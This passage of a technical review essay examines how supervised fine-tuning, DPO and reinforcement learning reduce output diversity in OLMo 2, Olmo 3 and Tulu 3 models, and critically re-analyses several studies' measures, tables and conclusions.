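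The researchers preregistered predictions that the base model would score above the SFT checkpoint, SFT above DPO, and the base model above the final release. They report that all three differences are significant on both prompt sets. However, the results table gives a corrected p-value of 1.0 for SFT against DPO on AlpacaEval, which would mean no evidence of a fall. This doesn't fit the effect size in the same row. The average fall between the two checkpoints is 0.675 times the standard deviation of the falls across prompts, and with 150 prompts an ordinary paired t-test would give a corrected p-value of around 10⁻¹³. On NoveltyBench, a somewhat larger effect on only 39 prompts has a p-value of 2.8 × 10⁻⁶. The printed figure is most likely missing its power of ten. When the researchers repeated the analysis on all 300 prompts without cutting the responses, all three differences were significant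 on both sets, with p-values below 10⁻¹³.

The score almost certainly falls at both stages, but it is harder to say how much of the fall represents lost variety. If the responses did not help predict one another, *a*ₙ would equal *h* and the score would be *h* × 2⁻ʰ. Ten unrelated responses with a surprise of 0.9 bits per byte would score 0.48, while ten unrelated responses in plainer prose, with a surprise of 0.45, would score 0.33. These are almost exactly the AlpacaEval scores of the base and SFT checkpoints. In principle, SFT could have produced that whole difference by making each response more conventional, without making the responses more alike.

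The surprise curves suggest that plainer prose isn't the full explanation. Khoriaty and colleagues report that each later checkpoint's curve lies below the base model's from the second response onwards, but they don't report this for the first response, where there is nothing yet to repeat. If plainer prose were the only cause, the gap should already appear at the first response.

The same formula limits the score to about 0.53, as long as reading other responses never makes a text harder to predict. The base model already scores nine-tenths of that maximum, which may be why its scores vary so little between prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.038 on AlpacaEval compared with 0.084 after SFT. The percentages in the table are therefore shares of the fall in this score, and another measure could divide the loss of variety differently.

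Khoriaty and colleagues found that their score correlates with word-based and embedding-based measures of the same responses. But they pooled the four checkpoints, so the correlation could come largely from the gap between the base model and the other three. The base model also received raw prompts, while the others received a chat template. This difference affects the comparison at the SFT step but not at the later steps.

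### A story-writing test with a different result

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested the same stages of OLMo 2 7B on fiction, together with an earlier OLMo 7B from July 2024. They concluded that DPO caused most of the loss of diversity.

The premises and human stories came from a Reddit forum where users post a premise and others write the story. The study used 53 premises with at least 50 human stories each. Every checkpoint wrote 50 stories per premise, each up to 500 tokens long and starting with the first 20 tokens of a different human story. Without such an opening, the base models often produced repetitive text or something that wasn't a story.

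Peeperkorn and colleagues measured variety in two ways. The first set of measures was applied to each premise separately and included the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different texts in a set. The score would be 1 for fifty identical stories and 50 for fifty stories with nothing in common. These per-premise measures declined with each stage. The second set, which pools the stories from all 53 premises and compares them with the human ones, showed the steep drop at DPO.

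The two pooled measures are recall and MAUVE. For recall, each story is represented as a point in embedding space, and each generated story is the centre of a sphere whose radius is the distance to its third-nearest generated neighbour. Recall is the share of human stories that lie inside at least one sphere. MAUVE compares the distributions of human and generated stories as a whole, and a low score can reflect either poor writing or a lack of variety. RLVR again had little effect.

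Recall can fall because the generated stories become more alike or because they move away from what people write. Peeperkorn and colleagues favour the first explanation, because more of the generated stories fell within the region of human writing after post-training, even though recall dropped. Their reading is reasonable, but it makes the case for DPO depend mostly on how well the stories cover human fiction. Khoriaty and colleagues instead measured how much ten answers to one prompt resemble one another. The nearest equivalent in the story experiment is the Vendi score, which declined more gradually. Peeperkorn and colleagues published the results for each stage only as graphs, so we can't break them down into percentages as above.

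### Why the two studies disagree

The difference between fiction and ordinary requests does not fully explain the disagreement, because Yang and colleagues also used story writing and found that SFT lowered the branching factor of OLMo 2 7B about twice as much as DPO did.

A better explanation may be that the two studies treated the openings of responses differently. Khoriaty and colleagues measured only the first 100 tokens at most, and sometimes no more than 50 bytes, or about ten words. Post-training narrows the beginning of a response most, so a model that learns during SFT to start every answer in a similar way will lose much of its score on this measure. Peeperkorn and colleagues supplied the beginnings, taken from 50 different people, so any stock opening the model had learned during SFT could not appear. The hundreds of tokens that followed left room for DPO to have an effect.

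The sampling rules probably add to the difference. At each step, Peeperkorn and colleagues kept only the most probable tokens that together held 95% of the probability, while Khoriaty and colleagues kept every token. The 95% cutoff removes more options from a base model, whose distribution is wide, than from an SFT model, so it should make the gap between the two models look smaller.

A third experiment, on larger models, provides some support for the explanation about openings. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, gave four 32-billion-parameter OLMo checkpoints the first 40% to 90% of a human story and sampled five continuations from each. With so much of the story already written, the models had no opening to choose. The researchers then represented the style of each continuation with embeddings designed to ignore its content. For stories from *The New Yorker*, they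 found the following:

| 32B checkpoint | Style variance among continuations of one opening (base = 1) | Average distance between those continuations (base = 1) | Style variance across stories (human = 1) | The same, using eight sentences per text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.03 | 2.50 |
| SFT | 0.83 | 1.14 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| DPO | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| RLVR | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.29 |

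Among continuations of the same opening, SFT lowered the variance by 17% but slightly increased the average distance between continuations. The two measures can move in opposite directions because variance depends on squared distances, which give outliers more weight. The base model may have produced a few continuations in very odd styles and many that were fairly similar. Its continuations were also only about 6 sentences long, compared with 31 after SFT, which makes the measurement of their average style noisier. DPO then cut the variance by more than half, and this fall is easier to trust because the SFT and DPO continuations were closer in length.

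SFT had by far the largest effect on variety across different stories, even when every text contributed the same number of sentences. In the same generated texts, DPO had the largest effect on variety among continuations of a single opening. In Peeperkorn and colleagues' study, however, pooling the premises made DPO stand out. So the disagreement evidently can't be explained only by whether a measure pools prompts or treats them one by one.

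The training data may also matter, since *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) finds that the main loss of diversity occurs at different stages in two lines of Olmo 3. For OLMo 2 7B, the explanation about openings is easy to test because Khoriaty and colleagues have released all their generated responses. Anyone could remove the first sentence of each response and score the rest. If SFT's share of the fall shrank sharply, the openings would explain much of the disagreement. If it stayed near three-quarters, something else would have to be the cause, such as the sampling rules or the comparison with human stories.

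### How much variety should there be?

Li and colleagues had models continue stories from *The New Yorker*, a task in which a model's style should vary about as much as the human writers' does. The base model's style variance across stories was six times the human level, or two and a half times when the comparison used equal numbers of sentences. SFT reduced the variance to near the human level on the first measure and to less than half the human level on the second. DPO reduced both further.

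Emotional content followed a similar pattern. Li and colleagues used a classifier to find sentences that expressed surprise, curiosity or conflict. These made up 41% of the human continuations, 79% of the base model's, 37% after SFT, 22% after DPO and 21% after RLVR. SFT brought the model closest to the human writers, and DPO moved it away again.

The base model still came closest to the human writing in overall style. On a measure of distance between distributions, where 0 means identical, its sentences were 0.25 from the human ones, compared with 0.41 after SFT and 0.53 after DPO. Li and colleagues attribute this to the base model's wide range, which covers much of the human range and a good deal outside it.

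The style of post-trained continuations also varied little with the source of the story. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with stories from a writing workshop and from a free self-publishing website. By the same measure of style, human texts from different sources were up to 0.61 apart, while the final model's continuations were at most 0.01 apart, even though the model was given at least 40% of each story. A good predictor would have continued a magazine story in a different style from an amateur one. The comparison covers only the final model and the human authors, so the differences could have disappeared at any stage, or the base model may never have fully reproduced them.

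## Three training routes from one base model: Olmo 3

OLMo 2 has one chain of checkpoints at each size, so a drop in variety after SFT could come from fine-tuning itself or from the particular examples Ai2 chose. For Olmo 3, Ai2 trained three lines of models from the same base, which allows a comparison. Think and Instruct both go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, but on different data. RL-Zero goes straight to reinforcement learning.

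In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Constantinos Karouzos, Xingwei Tan and Nikolaos Aletras measured output diversity at every stage of all three lines. Think lost most of its diversity at SFT, Instruct also lost a good deal at DPO, and RL-Zero lost very little. They conclude that where diversity is lost depends on the training data, not only on the training method. That may well be true, but the comparison is seriously flawed because Instruct's SFT stage didn't start from the base model.

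### What went into each line

For Think's SFT stage, Ai2 used about 2.27 million examples in which a model reasons at length before it answers. Two reasoning models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1, generated most of them. Nearly two-fifths are maths problems, and many prompts have up to 16 different answers. The largest maths set has about 753,000 examples but only around 47,000 different problems.

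The examples for Instruct contain no reasoning, and more of them are everyday conversations. Their answers also come from more models. Karouzos and colleagues list GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, but Ettinger and colleagues report that Ai2 replaced the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers with new ones from GPT-4.1. According to the technical report, the later stages differ too.

| | Think 7B | Instruct 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
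| Starting point for SFT | Olmo 3 base | Think's SFT checkpoint |
| SFT examples | 2.27 million | 2.15 million |
| SFT examples from WildChat (real users' chats) | 83,000 | 302,000 |
| Reasoning before the answer | Yes | No |
| DPO pairs | 200,000 | 260,000 |
| Responses in the DPO pairs | Qwen3 32B preferred to Qwen3 0.6B, both with reasoning | The same two models without reasoning, plus pairs ranked by a GPT model and longer conversations |
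| Length control in DPO | None | Similar lengths within each chat pair |
| RL prompts | 105,000, after removing easy ones | 172,000, with easier maths and code |
| Longest response in RL | 32,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |

Each RL-Zero version has its own kind of reward. No program can score ordinary chat, so another language model does, as in the other two routes. The name RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) therefore fits only loosely. Karouzos and colleagues give about 105,000 training prompts for each RL-Zero version, but Ettinger and colleagues report only 13,300 for the maths version.

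### Counting different answers

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints: the base model, three from Think, three from Instruct and six from RL-Zero, two of which Ai2 had trained for longer. Each checkpoint answered about 7,500 prompts from 15 tasks, 16 times per prompt. The tasks include summaries, code, maths, stories and questions about contested values. For the Think models, they deleted the reasoning and scored only the final answer, so different reasoning that led to the same answer did not count as variety.

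Their main measure turns each response into an embedding and takes the average distance between pairs. For *K* responses with embeddings *e*ᵢ,

$$D=1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

The cosine of two embeddings is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated, so sixteen identical responses have a distance of 0 and sixteen unrelated responses have a distance of 1.

The Vendi score, the effective number of different responses, comes from the same cosines. Put them in a *K*-by-*K* table, divide every entry by *K*, and find the eigenvalues λᵢ of the resulting matrix, which add up to 1. The score is

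$$V=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Bigr)$$

If a model gives one answer eight times and an unrelated answer eight times, two eigenvalues are ½ and the score is 2. A split of twelve and four lowers the score to about 1.75 because the rarer answer counts for less.

In the even split, 64 of the 120 pairs consist of unrelated responses, so the average distance is 0.53 even though there are only two different answers. Something similar seems to have happened on Alpaca, a set of general requests to an assistant. Between the base model and the final Think model, the average distance fell by more than half, from 0.319 to 0.146, while the Vendi score fell only from 2.2 to 2.0. The base model's responses may have formed a few groups, such as proper answers and failed ones, with little variety inside each.

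The other two measures are expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) and a score based on natural language inference (NLI). EAD compares wording, while the NLI score uses a classifier to detect whether responses imply or contradict each other.

### Stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues express each change in average distance as a percentage of the base model's value and average it over the 15 tasks.

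| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Kept at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The average distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8 in both final models, so by this measure 16 samples from either one contain fewer than two different answers. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the final Think model had a Vendi score of 1.3.

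Reinforcement learning had little effect on either line. It lowered Instruct's variety by five points on average, and about half of that loss comes from GSM8K, where DPO had raised variety by 21 points and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 37. Without GSM8K, the average loss would be about two points.

On many tasks, diversity of meaning and diversity of wording moved in opposite directions. For stories written to a premise, the average distance fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in the final Think model, while the wording score rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Karouzos and colleagues infer that post-trained models use varied language to express much the same content.

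There is another possible reason for the rise in the wording score. EAD pools all 16 responses and divides the number of distinct word sequences by the number one would expect from random draws:

$$\mathrm{EAD}_n=\frac{U}{V\bigl(1-(1-1/V)^T\bigr)}$$

Here *U* is the number of distinct sequences of *n* tokens, *T* is the total number of sequences and *V* is the vocabulary size. The researchers average the score over sequences of one to five tokens. With *V* at 100,000 and *T* at 10,000, the expected number of distinct sequences is about 9,500, so the score is close to the share of sequences that are distinct. A single story that keeps repeating a paragraph lowers the score. Peeperkorn and colleagues found that the OLMo base models often wrote repetitive text unless they were given the opening of a human story. If the Olmo 3 base model did the same, some of the rise from 0.23 to 0.80 means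 only that the trained model stopped repeating itself within a story.

The wording score didn't rise on every task; in the Think line, it fell on GSM8K, algebra, both code-writing tasks and one of the three summary tasks. So varied wording around a fixed meaning fairly describes stories and long replies to users, but not short solutions to problems.

### The shared ancestor

The stage table compares both SFT checkpoints with the base model. This is the right comparison for Think, but Instruct's SFT stage started from Think's SFT checkpoint because Ai2 had found that this gave better results. In a test on an intermediate 7B model, the average over ten benchmarks was 47.8 with Think's SFT first and 44.5 without it.

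The results look different when the checkpoints are listed in the order Ai2 trained them. The figures below are percentages of the base model's average distance.

| Line | Base | Think SFT | Instruct SFT | DPO | RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | 100 | 38 | not used | 33 | 38 |
| Instruct | 100 | 38 | 62 | 39 | 34 |

Compared with the model it started from, Instruct's SFT stage raised variety from 38% to 62% of the base level. DPO then removed almost exactly what SFT had added. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge the increase. They calculate that SFT recovered a median of 40% of the variety lost on each task, and say that this partly reflects the effect of retraining a narrowed model. But their stage table records a loss of 38 points for the SFT stage, and much of their argument depends on the difference between 62 and 38.

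The recovery was also uneven. On eight tasks, variety rose from 37% of the base level to 80%. These were the three summary tasks, the three maths tasks, TruthfulQA and CRUXEval, which asks what a short program will output. On the other seven, it went from 39% to only 42%, and on two of them it fell. Those seven include general requests, stories, contested questions and the two code-writing tasks, so Instruct's SFT restored little variety on most of the open-ended tasks, where users might most want varied responses.

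Some of the recovered variety was probably not worth having. For summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, a judge model preferred Think's SFT output to the reference summary 97% of the time. It preferred Instruct's SFT output only 20% of the time, compared with 48% for the base model's. After DPO, Instruct's figure rose to 95%, while its variety on this task fell from 80% of the base level to 27%. DPO seems to have replaced varied but mostly poor summaries with good ones that were similar to each other. This explanation doesn't fit summaries of Reddit posts, where Instruct's SFT checkpoint did much better than Think's.

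### Does the data decide where variety is lost?

The shared base model strengthens Karouzos and colleagues' case in one respect. The same method, SFT with cross-entropy, sharply reduced variety in one run and increased it in the next, so whether SFT narrows a model evidently depends on the starting model and the training examples. This is expected from a loss that pulls a model towards the spread of its training examples. A model with a wide distribution gets narrower when trained on similar answers, and one that has become too narrow can widen again when its new examples are more varied.

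Karouzos and colleagues have much weaker support for their more specific explanation, that Think's steep loss of variety came from having only two teacher models. They advise developers who value variety to use several. The lines' training data also differ in subject, in whether the examples contain reasoning, in how often the same prompt recurs, and in how Ai2 filtered the answers. For instance, Ai2 ran tests on the answers to a large set of code problems in the Think data and discarded those that failed, which can remove variety however many teachers there are.

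Reasoning may matter even more than the number of teachers. A model that reasons first may settle on its answer before it writes the text that Karouzos and colleagues score. They tried to rule this out by suppressing the reasoning when they ran the Think models. This changed variety little on most tasks but made the summaries more varied.

The results for separate tasks also fit the teacher explanation poorly. Having many teachers should help most where models' opinions differ. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested questions about values, Think kept 22% of the base model's variety, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to its two teachers. But Instruct, with its broader data, also kept 22%. Karouzos and colleagues also say that Think's SFT checkpoint lost more variety than Instruct's on all 15 tasks, but in their own figures Instruct's lost more on IFEval (precise instructions)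 and WildBench (difficult requests from real users), and the two tied on HumanEval (code writing).

Nobody can separate these influences with only two lines, each trained once. The stage of the loss does vary with the data in these models, but this is a correlation between two cases that differ in many ways at once. Karouzos and colleagues partly acknowledge this by writing that the location of the loss "co-varies" with the data, but elsewhere they write that data composition determines it.

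They also note that Think and Instruct ended at similar levels, 38% and 34%, and infer that data affects the route but not the final level. This similarity too is less informative than it looks, because both lines passed through the same checkpoint, at 38%, and so did not reach their final levels independently. The later stages took Think back to 38%, while Instruct rose well above that level before falling slightly below it.

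Training the base model directly on Instruct's SFT data would remove the shared ancestor. Ai2 must have done something close to this for its benchmark comparison, but Ettinger and colleagues report only accuracy for that run. *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026), a study of language models and creativity, fine-tuned the same 7B base model on a mixture based on the Instruct data, with no Think stage, so outsiders can evidently do it too. If such a model kept 85% of the base model's variety on these 15 tasks, most of the loss that the stage table assigns to Instruct's SFT would actually come from Think. If it kept about 60%, the order of training would matter little and the table would be roughly right.

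Even that run wouldn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers. That would require having one, two or ten models write the answers while keeping the prompts, the answer format and the number of examples fixed.

### Why did DPO take so little from Think?

DPO lowered variety by 4 points in Think and by 23 in Instruct. Think had less variety left after SFT, but DPO also removed a smaller share of it, about 12% compared with 37% for Instruct.

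Karouzos and colleagues argue that Think was already too narrow for DPO to have much effect. In a narrow model, they say, the preferred and rejected responses are both close to what the model would write anyway, so the contrast between them is small, and so are the updates. When a model still has a wide spread, DPO strongly suppresses its unlikely responses.

The pattern across tasks is consistent with this. On the eight tasks where Instruct's SFT had restored the most variety, DPO reduced variety from 80% of the base level to 44%. On the other seven tasks, variety fell only from 42% to 33%.

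The proposed mechanism is doubtful, though. Write *m* for the quantity that DPO tries to increase, which is how much the model has raised the preferred response relative to the rejected one since the start of the stage, in log probability. The gradient of the loss for one pair is

$$\nabla L=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\bigl[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\bigr]$$

At the start of DPO the model hasn't changed yet, so *m* is 0 and σ(−β*m*) is ½ for every pair, whether the model is narrow or wide. The first updates would be small only if the bracket were small, meaning that the two responses pull the weights in nearly the same direction. This might happen if Think had written both responses. But for Think's pairs, Ai2 took the preferred responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter version, so that they would differ a lot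 in quality.

DPO's updates to Think also can't have been negligible. Ettinger and colleagues report that during this stage the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 67.8 to 75.1 and its entropy fell.

A simpler explanation is that DPO changed a part of Think's output that Karouzos and colleagues didn't score. Think's preference pairs contain long reasoning, and much of DPO's effect may have been on that reasoning. The responses in Instruct's pairs consist entirely of the kind of text that the diversity measures examine. Comparing the variety of Think's reasoning before and after DPO could test this explanation, but Karouzos and colleagues leave that to future work.

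### Reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, and at least 71% on every task when averaged across versions. The type of reward made some difference. Karouzos and colleagues report that the version trained with instruction-following rewards kept 99% and the one trained with code rewards kept 88%. The figures for maths and general chat below are derived from the same scores.

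| RL-Zero version | Variety kept | Correct on GSM8K | Fully correct on IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction following | 99% | 49.8% | 59.7% |
| Maths | 95% | 61.0% | 47.7% |
| Code | 88% | 58.2% | 47.0% |
| General chat | 87% | 61.0% | 46.6% |
| Base model, for comparison | 100% | 56.0% | 44.7% |

Karouzos and colleagues believe that a model loses more variety when the reward is more specific. For example, a program has to pass its tests, while a maths problem can be solved in many ways. Their own data give several reasons to doubt this. The general chat version had the least specific reward but kept slightly less variety than the code version. The 99% figure for instruction following also depends heavily on CRUXEval, where variety doubled from 0.239 to 0.491 for no obvious reason. Without that task, the figure is 93%.

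The longer code run is even harder to reconcile with their account. On the eight tasks that involve summaries, requests, stories or contested questions, it kept 94% of the base model's variety, while the ordinary code version kept 85%. If pass-or-fail rewards narrow a model, more training on them should narrow it further.

The RL-Zero models keep much of this variety but do little better than the base model on most tasks. They answered 50–61% of GSM8K questions correctly, compared with 93% for the final Think model and 80% for the final Instruct model. In story writing, a judge model picked the RL-Zero models' stories over the base model's only about half the time, but picked the final Think and Instruct models' stories over the base model's 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models may have stayed varied on these tasks mainly because their training changed them so little.

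Karouzos and colleagues suggest that leaving out the penalty for moving away from the starting model, as Ai2 did for RL-Zero, may be one way to preserve variety. This can't explain the difference between the lines, because Ai2 also left it out of reinforcement learning for Think and Instruct. RL-Zero differs from those two by skipping SFT and DPO. Dropping the penalty also doesn't guarantee variety. If every correct answer earns the same reward, the objective doesn't favour a model that gives many correct answers over one that always gives the same correct answer.

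In one case, an RL-Zero model improved greatly while its outputs stayed varied overall. On HumanEval, the base model solved 1.6% of the problems on a single attempt, and the longer RL-Zero code run solved 66.5%. The code run's average distance was 0.439, slightly above the base model's 0.411, although its correct solutions closely resembled one another.

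## Variety among correct answers and success over repeated attempts

A model's answers can become less varied because it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a base model answers a maths problem sixteen times, giving the right answer eight times and eight different wrong answers. If post-training replaces the wrong answers with right ones, the answers become more alike, but nothing useful is lost. The usual diversity measures score right and wrong answers together, so they can't distinguish this improvement from a loss of variety among correct answers.

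### How fewer mistakes reduce variety

If a model answers a question correctly with probability *a*, the average distance between two of its answers is

$$D=a^2D_{cc}+2a(1-a)D_{cw}+(1-a)^2D_{ww}$$

where *D*_cc is the average distance between two correct answers, *D*_cw between a correct and a wrong one, and *D*_ww between two wrong ones. Say these are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. A model that is right half the time then has an average distance of 0.275. If its accuracy rises to 95% and the three distances stay the same, the average falls to 0.12. More than half of the variety has gone, although the correct answers are exactly as varied as before.

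To test whether variety fell only because the model gives fewer wrong answers, one has to mark every answer and compare the variety of the correct ones before and after training, preferably on the same questions. A user may also care how many different correct answers appear in a fixed number of samples, which depends on accuracy as well as on *D*_cc.

The objection also assumes that the user wants the questions solved. Someone who uses a model to predict what students will write in an exam needs it to reproduce their mistakes at about the rate students make them. Even a user who only wants answers loses any sign that the model was unsure if it used to give several different answers to a question and now always gives the same wrong one.

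### Counting programs that run

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, tested the objection with computer programs, because a machine can check both whether a program works and what it does. They took 108 problems from programming competitions and removed the task, leaving a description of the input, an example and the name of a function to write. One input is a list of groups of four numbers, which a program could sort, add up or treat as map coordinates.

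Each model wrote 32 programs per problem, and the researchers ran every program on a fixed set of test inputs. A program is valid if it returns something on every input without an error. Two valid programs count as the same if their outputs match on all the inputs. The researchers call their score effective semantic diversity, and for *K* programs it is

$$E=\frac{\text{number of different behaviours among valid programs}}{K}$$

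If 12 of one model's 32 programs run and all 12 behave differently, its score is 0.375. If 28 of another model's 32 programs run but show only 16 different behaviours, its score is 0.5. The second model gives the user more distinct working programs, even though its working programs repeat each other more.

Shypula and colleagues compared models that shared a base and received the same prompt, using Tulu 2, Tulu 3 and Meta's own Llama models. Every kind of post-training raised the score above the base model's, and the score was higher after reinforcement learning than after SFT. The comparison between SFT and reinforcement learning used nine pairs, all from Tulu 3 and Tulu 3.1. Its p-value of 0.004 is the lowest their test can give with nine pairs, so the reinforcement learning checkpoint must have scored higher in every pair. Among valid programs alone, the difference was reversed, with the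 same p-value. Preference training made the valid programs more repetitive, but it produced so many more of them that the number of distinct ones still rose.

The nine pairs are weaker evidence than the p-value suggests, because they come from only five checkpoints tested with three prompt formats. The reinforcement learning checkpoints had also already gone through DPO, although the paper gives reinforcement learning much of the credit. They didn't differ significantly from the DPO checkpoints in a direct comparison, and the DPO checkpoints did slightly better in a second version of the test, where programs had to return a list of fewer than 1,000 integers. Most of Tulu 3's gain over SFT was therefore probably present by the end of DPO.

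The standard for a valid program is also very low. A program that returns its input unchanged passes, and one that adds 1 to every number counts as a different program. The score is a sound way to count working programs that aren't duplicates, but a high score is little evidence that the programs contain different ideas.

### The same question for stories

Nobody can run a story, so for 100 story premises the researchers asked GPT-4.1 mini to rate the quality of each story and the similarity of pairs. With quality *q* and similarity both between 0 and 1, a pair of stories scores

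$$d(y,y')=q(y)\,q(y')\,\bigl(1-\mathrm{sim}(y,y')\bigr)$$

The figures below are averages over the three prompt formats, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Tulu 3 checkpoint | Quality | Variety, ignoring quality | Variety weighted by quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B base | 32.9 | 71.7 | 9.3 |
| 8B SFT | 57.2 | 58.6 | 19.4 |
| 8B DPO | 88.4 | 31.6 | 19.2 |
| 8B RLVR | 89.1 | 28.2 | 18.8 |
| 70B base | 49.7 | 65.6 | 15.3 |
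| 70B SFT | 62.1 | 55.1 | 19.4 |
| 70B DPO | 89.9 | 27.4 | 18.5 |
| 70B RLVR | 90.7 | 26.0 | 18.1 |

The base models write the most varied stories, but also by far the worst. When the variety score is weighted by quality, SFT doubles it for the 8B model and raises it by about a quarter for the 70B model. After SFT the weighted score hardly changes, because DPO improves quality but roughly halves variety.

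In the nine Tulu 3 and 3.1 pairs, the quality-weighted variety score for stories rose between SFT and reinforcement learning in four and fell in five. This doesn't fit Shypula and colleagues' conclusion that DPO and reinforcement learning checkpoints clearly beat SFT checkpoints on this measure. For Tulu 3's stories, it seems safer to say that preference training left quality-weighted variety roughly unchanged.

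Even that depends on the formula, which weights each pair by the product of the two stories' quality scores, so a 50% rise in both scores more than doubles the pair's weight. If quality counted only once, the 8B model's score would fall by about a quarter between SFT and the final release, judging by the averages in the table. No weighting is obviously correct, and the choice of how much a dull story counts against a model determines whether preference training looks neutral or harmful here.

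### Correct answers in Olmo 3

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* applies a stricter standard to Olmo 3, on six tests where a program can mark the answers. For each test, Karouzos and colleagues calculated the average distance between all sixteen answers, *D*_a, and between the correct ones alone, *D*_c, which requires at least two correct answers to a prompt. From these one can work out how much of the total loss remains among correct answers:

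$$s=\frac{D_c^{\text{base}}-D_c^{\text{final}}}{D_a^{\text{base}}-D_a^{\text{final}}}$$

If *s* is near 0, the model mostly lost incorrect answers. If *s* is near 1, variety fell about as much among the correct answers as among all answers.

The paper's text gives the share as 83% on IFEval (precise instructions), 57–64% on maths, 38% on MBPP (short Python programs) and under 10% on HumanEval (also code writing). Its table gives different results for some of these. The figures below compare the base model with the final Instruct model.

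| Test | Distance between all answers, base and final | Distance between correct answers, base and final | Share remaining, from the table | Share stated in the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval | 0.349, 0.154 | 0.333, 0.155 | 91% | 83% |
| GSM8K | 0.172, 0.078 | 0.135, 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% |
| MATH algebra | 0.146, 0.057 | 0.119, 0.057 | 70% | 57–64% |
| MATH geometry | 0.198, 0.101 | 0.145, 0.087 | 60% | 57–64% |
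| MBPP | 0.291, 0.069 | 0.196, 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
| HumanEval | 0.411, 0.093 | 0.123, 0.091 | 10% | under 10% |

For Think, the same calculation gives 95% on IFEval, about 70% on the maths tests and 65% on MBPP. The largest discrepancy is on MBPP, where the stated 38% is exactly 100% minus 62%, so the 38% may be the share due to mistakes, reported by accident. If so, most of the loss on MBPP is real narrowing, and the paper's remark that less of the loss on code is genuine holds only for HumanEval.

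Another measure in the paper supports the same conclusion. It compares the syntax trees of correct programs, ignoring meaning, and ranges from 0 for programs built from the same fragments to 1 for programs with none in common. On MBPP, the average fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think. On HumanEval, it was 0.59 in both the base model and Instruct, and fell only to 0.53 in Think.

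HumanEval is a poor test of the objection because the base model solved so few of its problems. The model's accuracy is given as 1.6% in one table and 18% in another. If the lower figure is right, the base model found a correct solution in sixteen tries for only about 23 of the 164 problems, and fewer would have had the two correct solutions needed to measure a distance between them. The small loss of variety among correct answers might then reflect a handful of easy problems.

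The other tests have a milder version of this problem. In geometry, the base model solved half the problems at least once and Think solved 60%, so the correct answers come from partly different problems. The problems the base model solved were probably easier, and easy problems tend to have one obvious solution, so the comparison may understate the variety among the base model's correct answers. Comparing only the problems that both models solved at least twice would remove this bias.

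The high share on IFEval has a different weakness. IFEval marks a reply as correct if it obeys instructions that a program can check, such as leaving out commas, so a rambling reply can pass. Some of the "correct" variety that post-training removed may therefore have been bad writing. Shypula and colleagues had the same difficulty with their programs, because a weak model appears more varied when the standard for a good answer is lower.

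The objection is therefore partly right on maths and mostly wrong on IFEval. On GSM8K, though, both models' correct answers varied little. By the Vendi score, the base model had effectively 1.7 different answers among its eight or nine correct ones per problem, and Think had 1.3 among about fifteen.

### What a majority vote gains

A simple way to get one reliable answer from a model is to sample it repeatedly and take the most common answer. On GSM8K, doing this with sixteen samples raised the base model's accuracy from 56.0% to 80.4%. It raised the RL-Zero models' accuracy by 22 to 26 points and Think's by only 0.4 points, to 93.4%.

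Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's small gain to the similarity of its correct answers, but Think also had little room to improve. A vote can only pick an answer that appears in at least one sample, and each model's sixteen samples included a correct answer on 94–97% of the problems. Even a perfect choice among the samples would have added only a few points to Think's 93%.

Taking a majority vote fully sharpens the base model's final answers, so a post-training method that only sharpened those answers should bring its accuracy on one attempt to about 80%. The final Instruct model got 80%. Think got 93%, so it must have changed which answer was the most common on many problems, perhaps because it reasons at length before answering.

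Separating the effect of variety from that of accuracy requires models that are about equally accurate. On MATH algebra, the RL-Zero maths model and Think with its written reasoning suppressed each got about 49% on one attempt. Voting over repeated attempts added 15 points for the RL-Zero model and 7 for Think. The researchers connect the larger gain to the RL-Zero model having twice as much variety among its correct answers.

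However, that can't be the direct cause, because a vote counts only final answers, and all correct solutions to an algebra problem end in the same answer. A more likely cause is that Think's correct answers were concentrated on fewer problems. In sixteen attempts, Think without its reasoning solved 68% of the problems at least once, while the RL-Zero model solved 79%. A vote adds nothing on a problem that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, but it helps when the model's answers vary and the correct one is the most common.

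Voting can also lower accuracy. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, it reduced the base model's accuracy from 10.0% to 8.6% and Think's from 8.6% to 6.9%. If the model's most common answer is a misconception, sharpening makes the model give it more often.

### Success in *k* attempts

When a program or proof checker can recognise a correct answer, one successful attempt is enough, and the user doesn't need to take a vote among the attempts. The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

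Nobody knows *p* exactly, so researchers draw *N* answers to each problem, count the correct ones, *c*, and average the following over problems:

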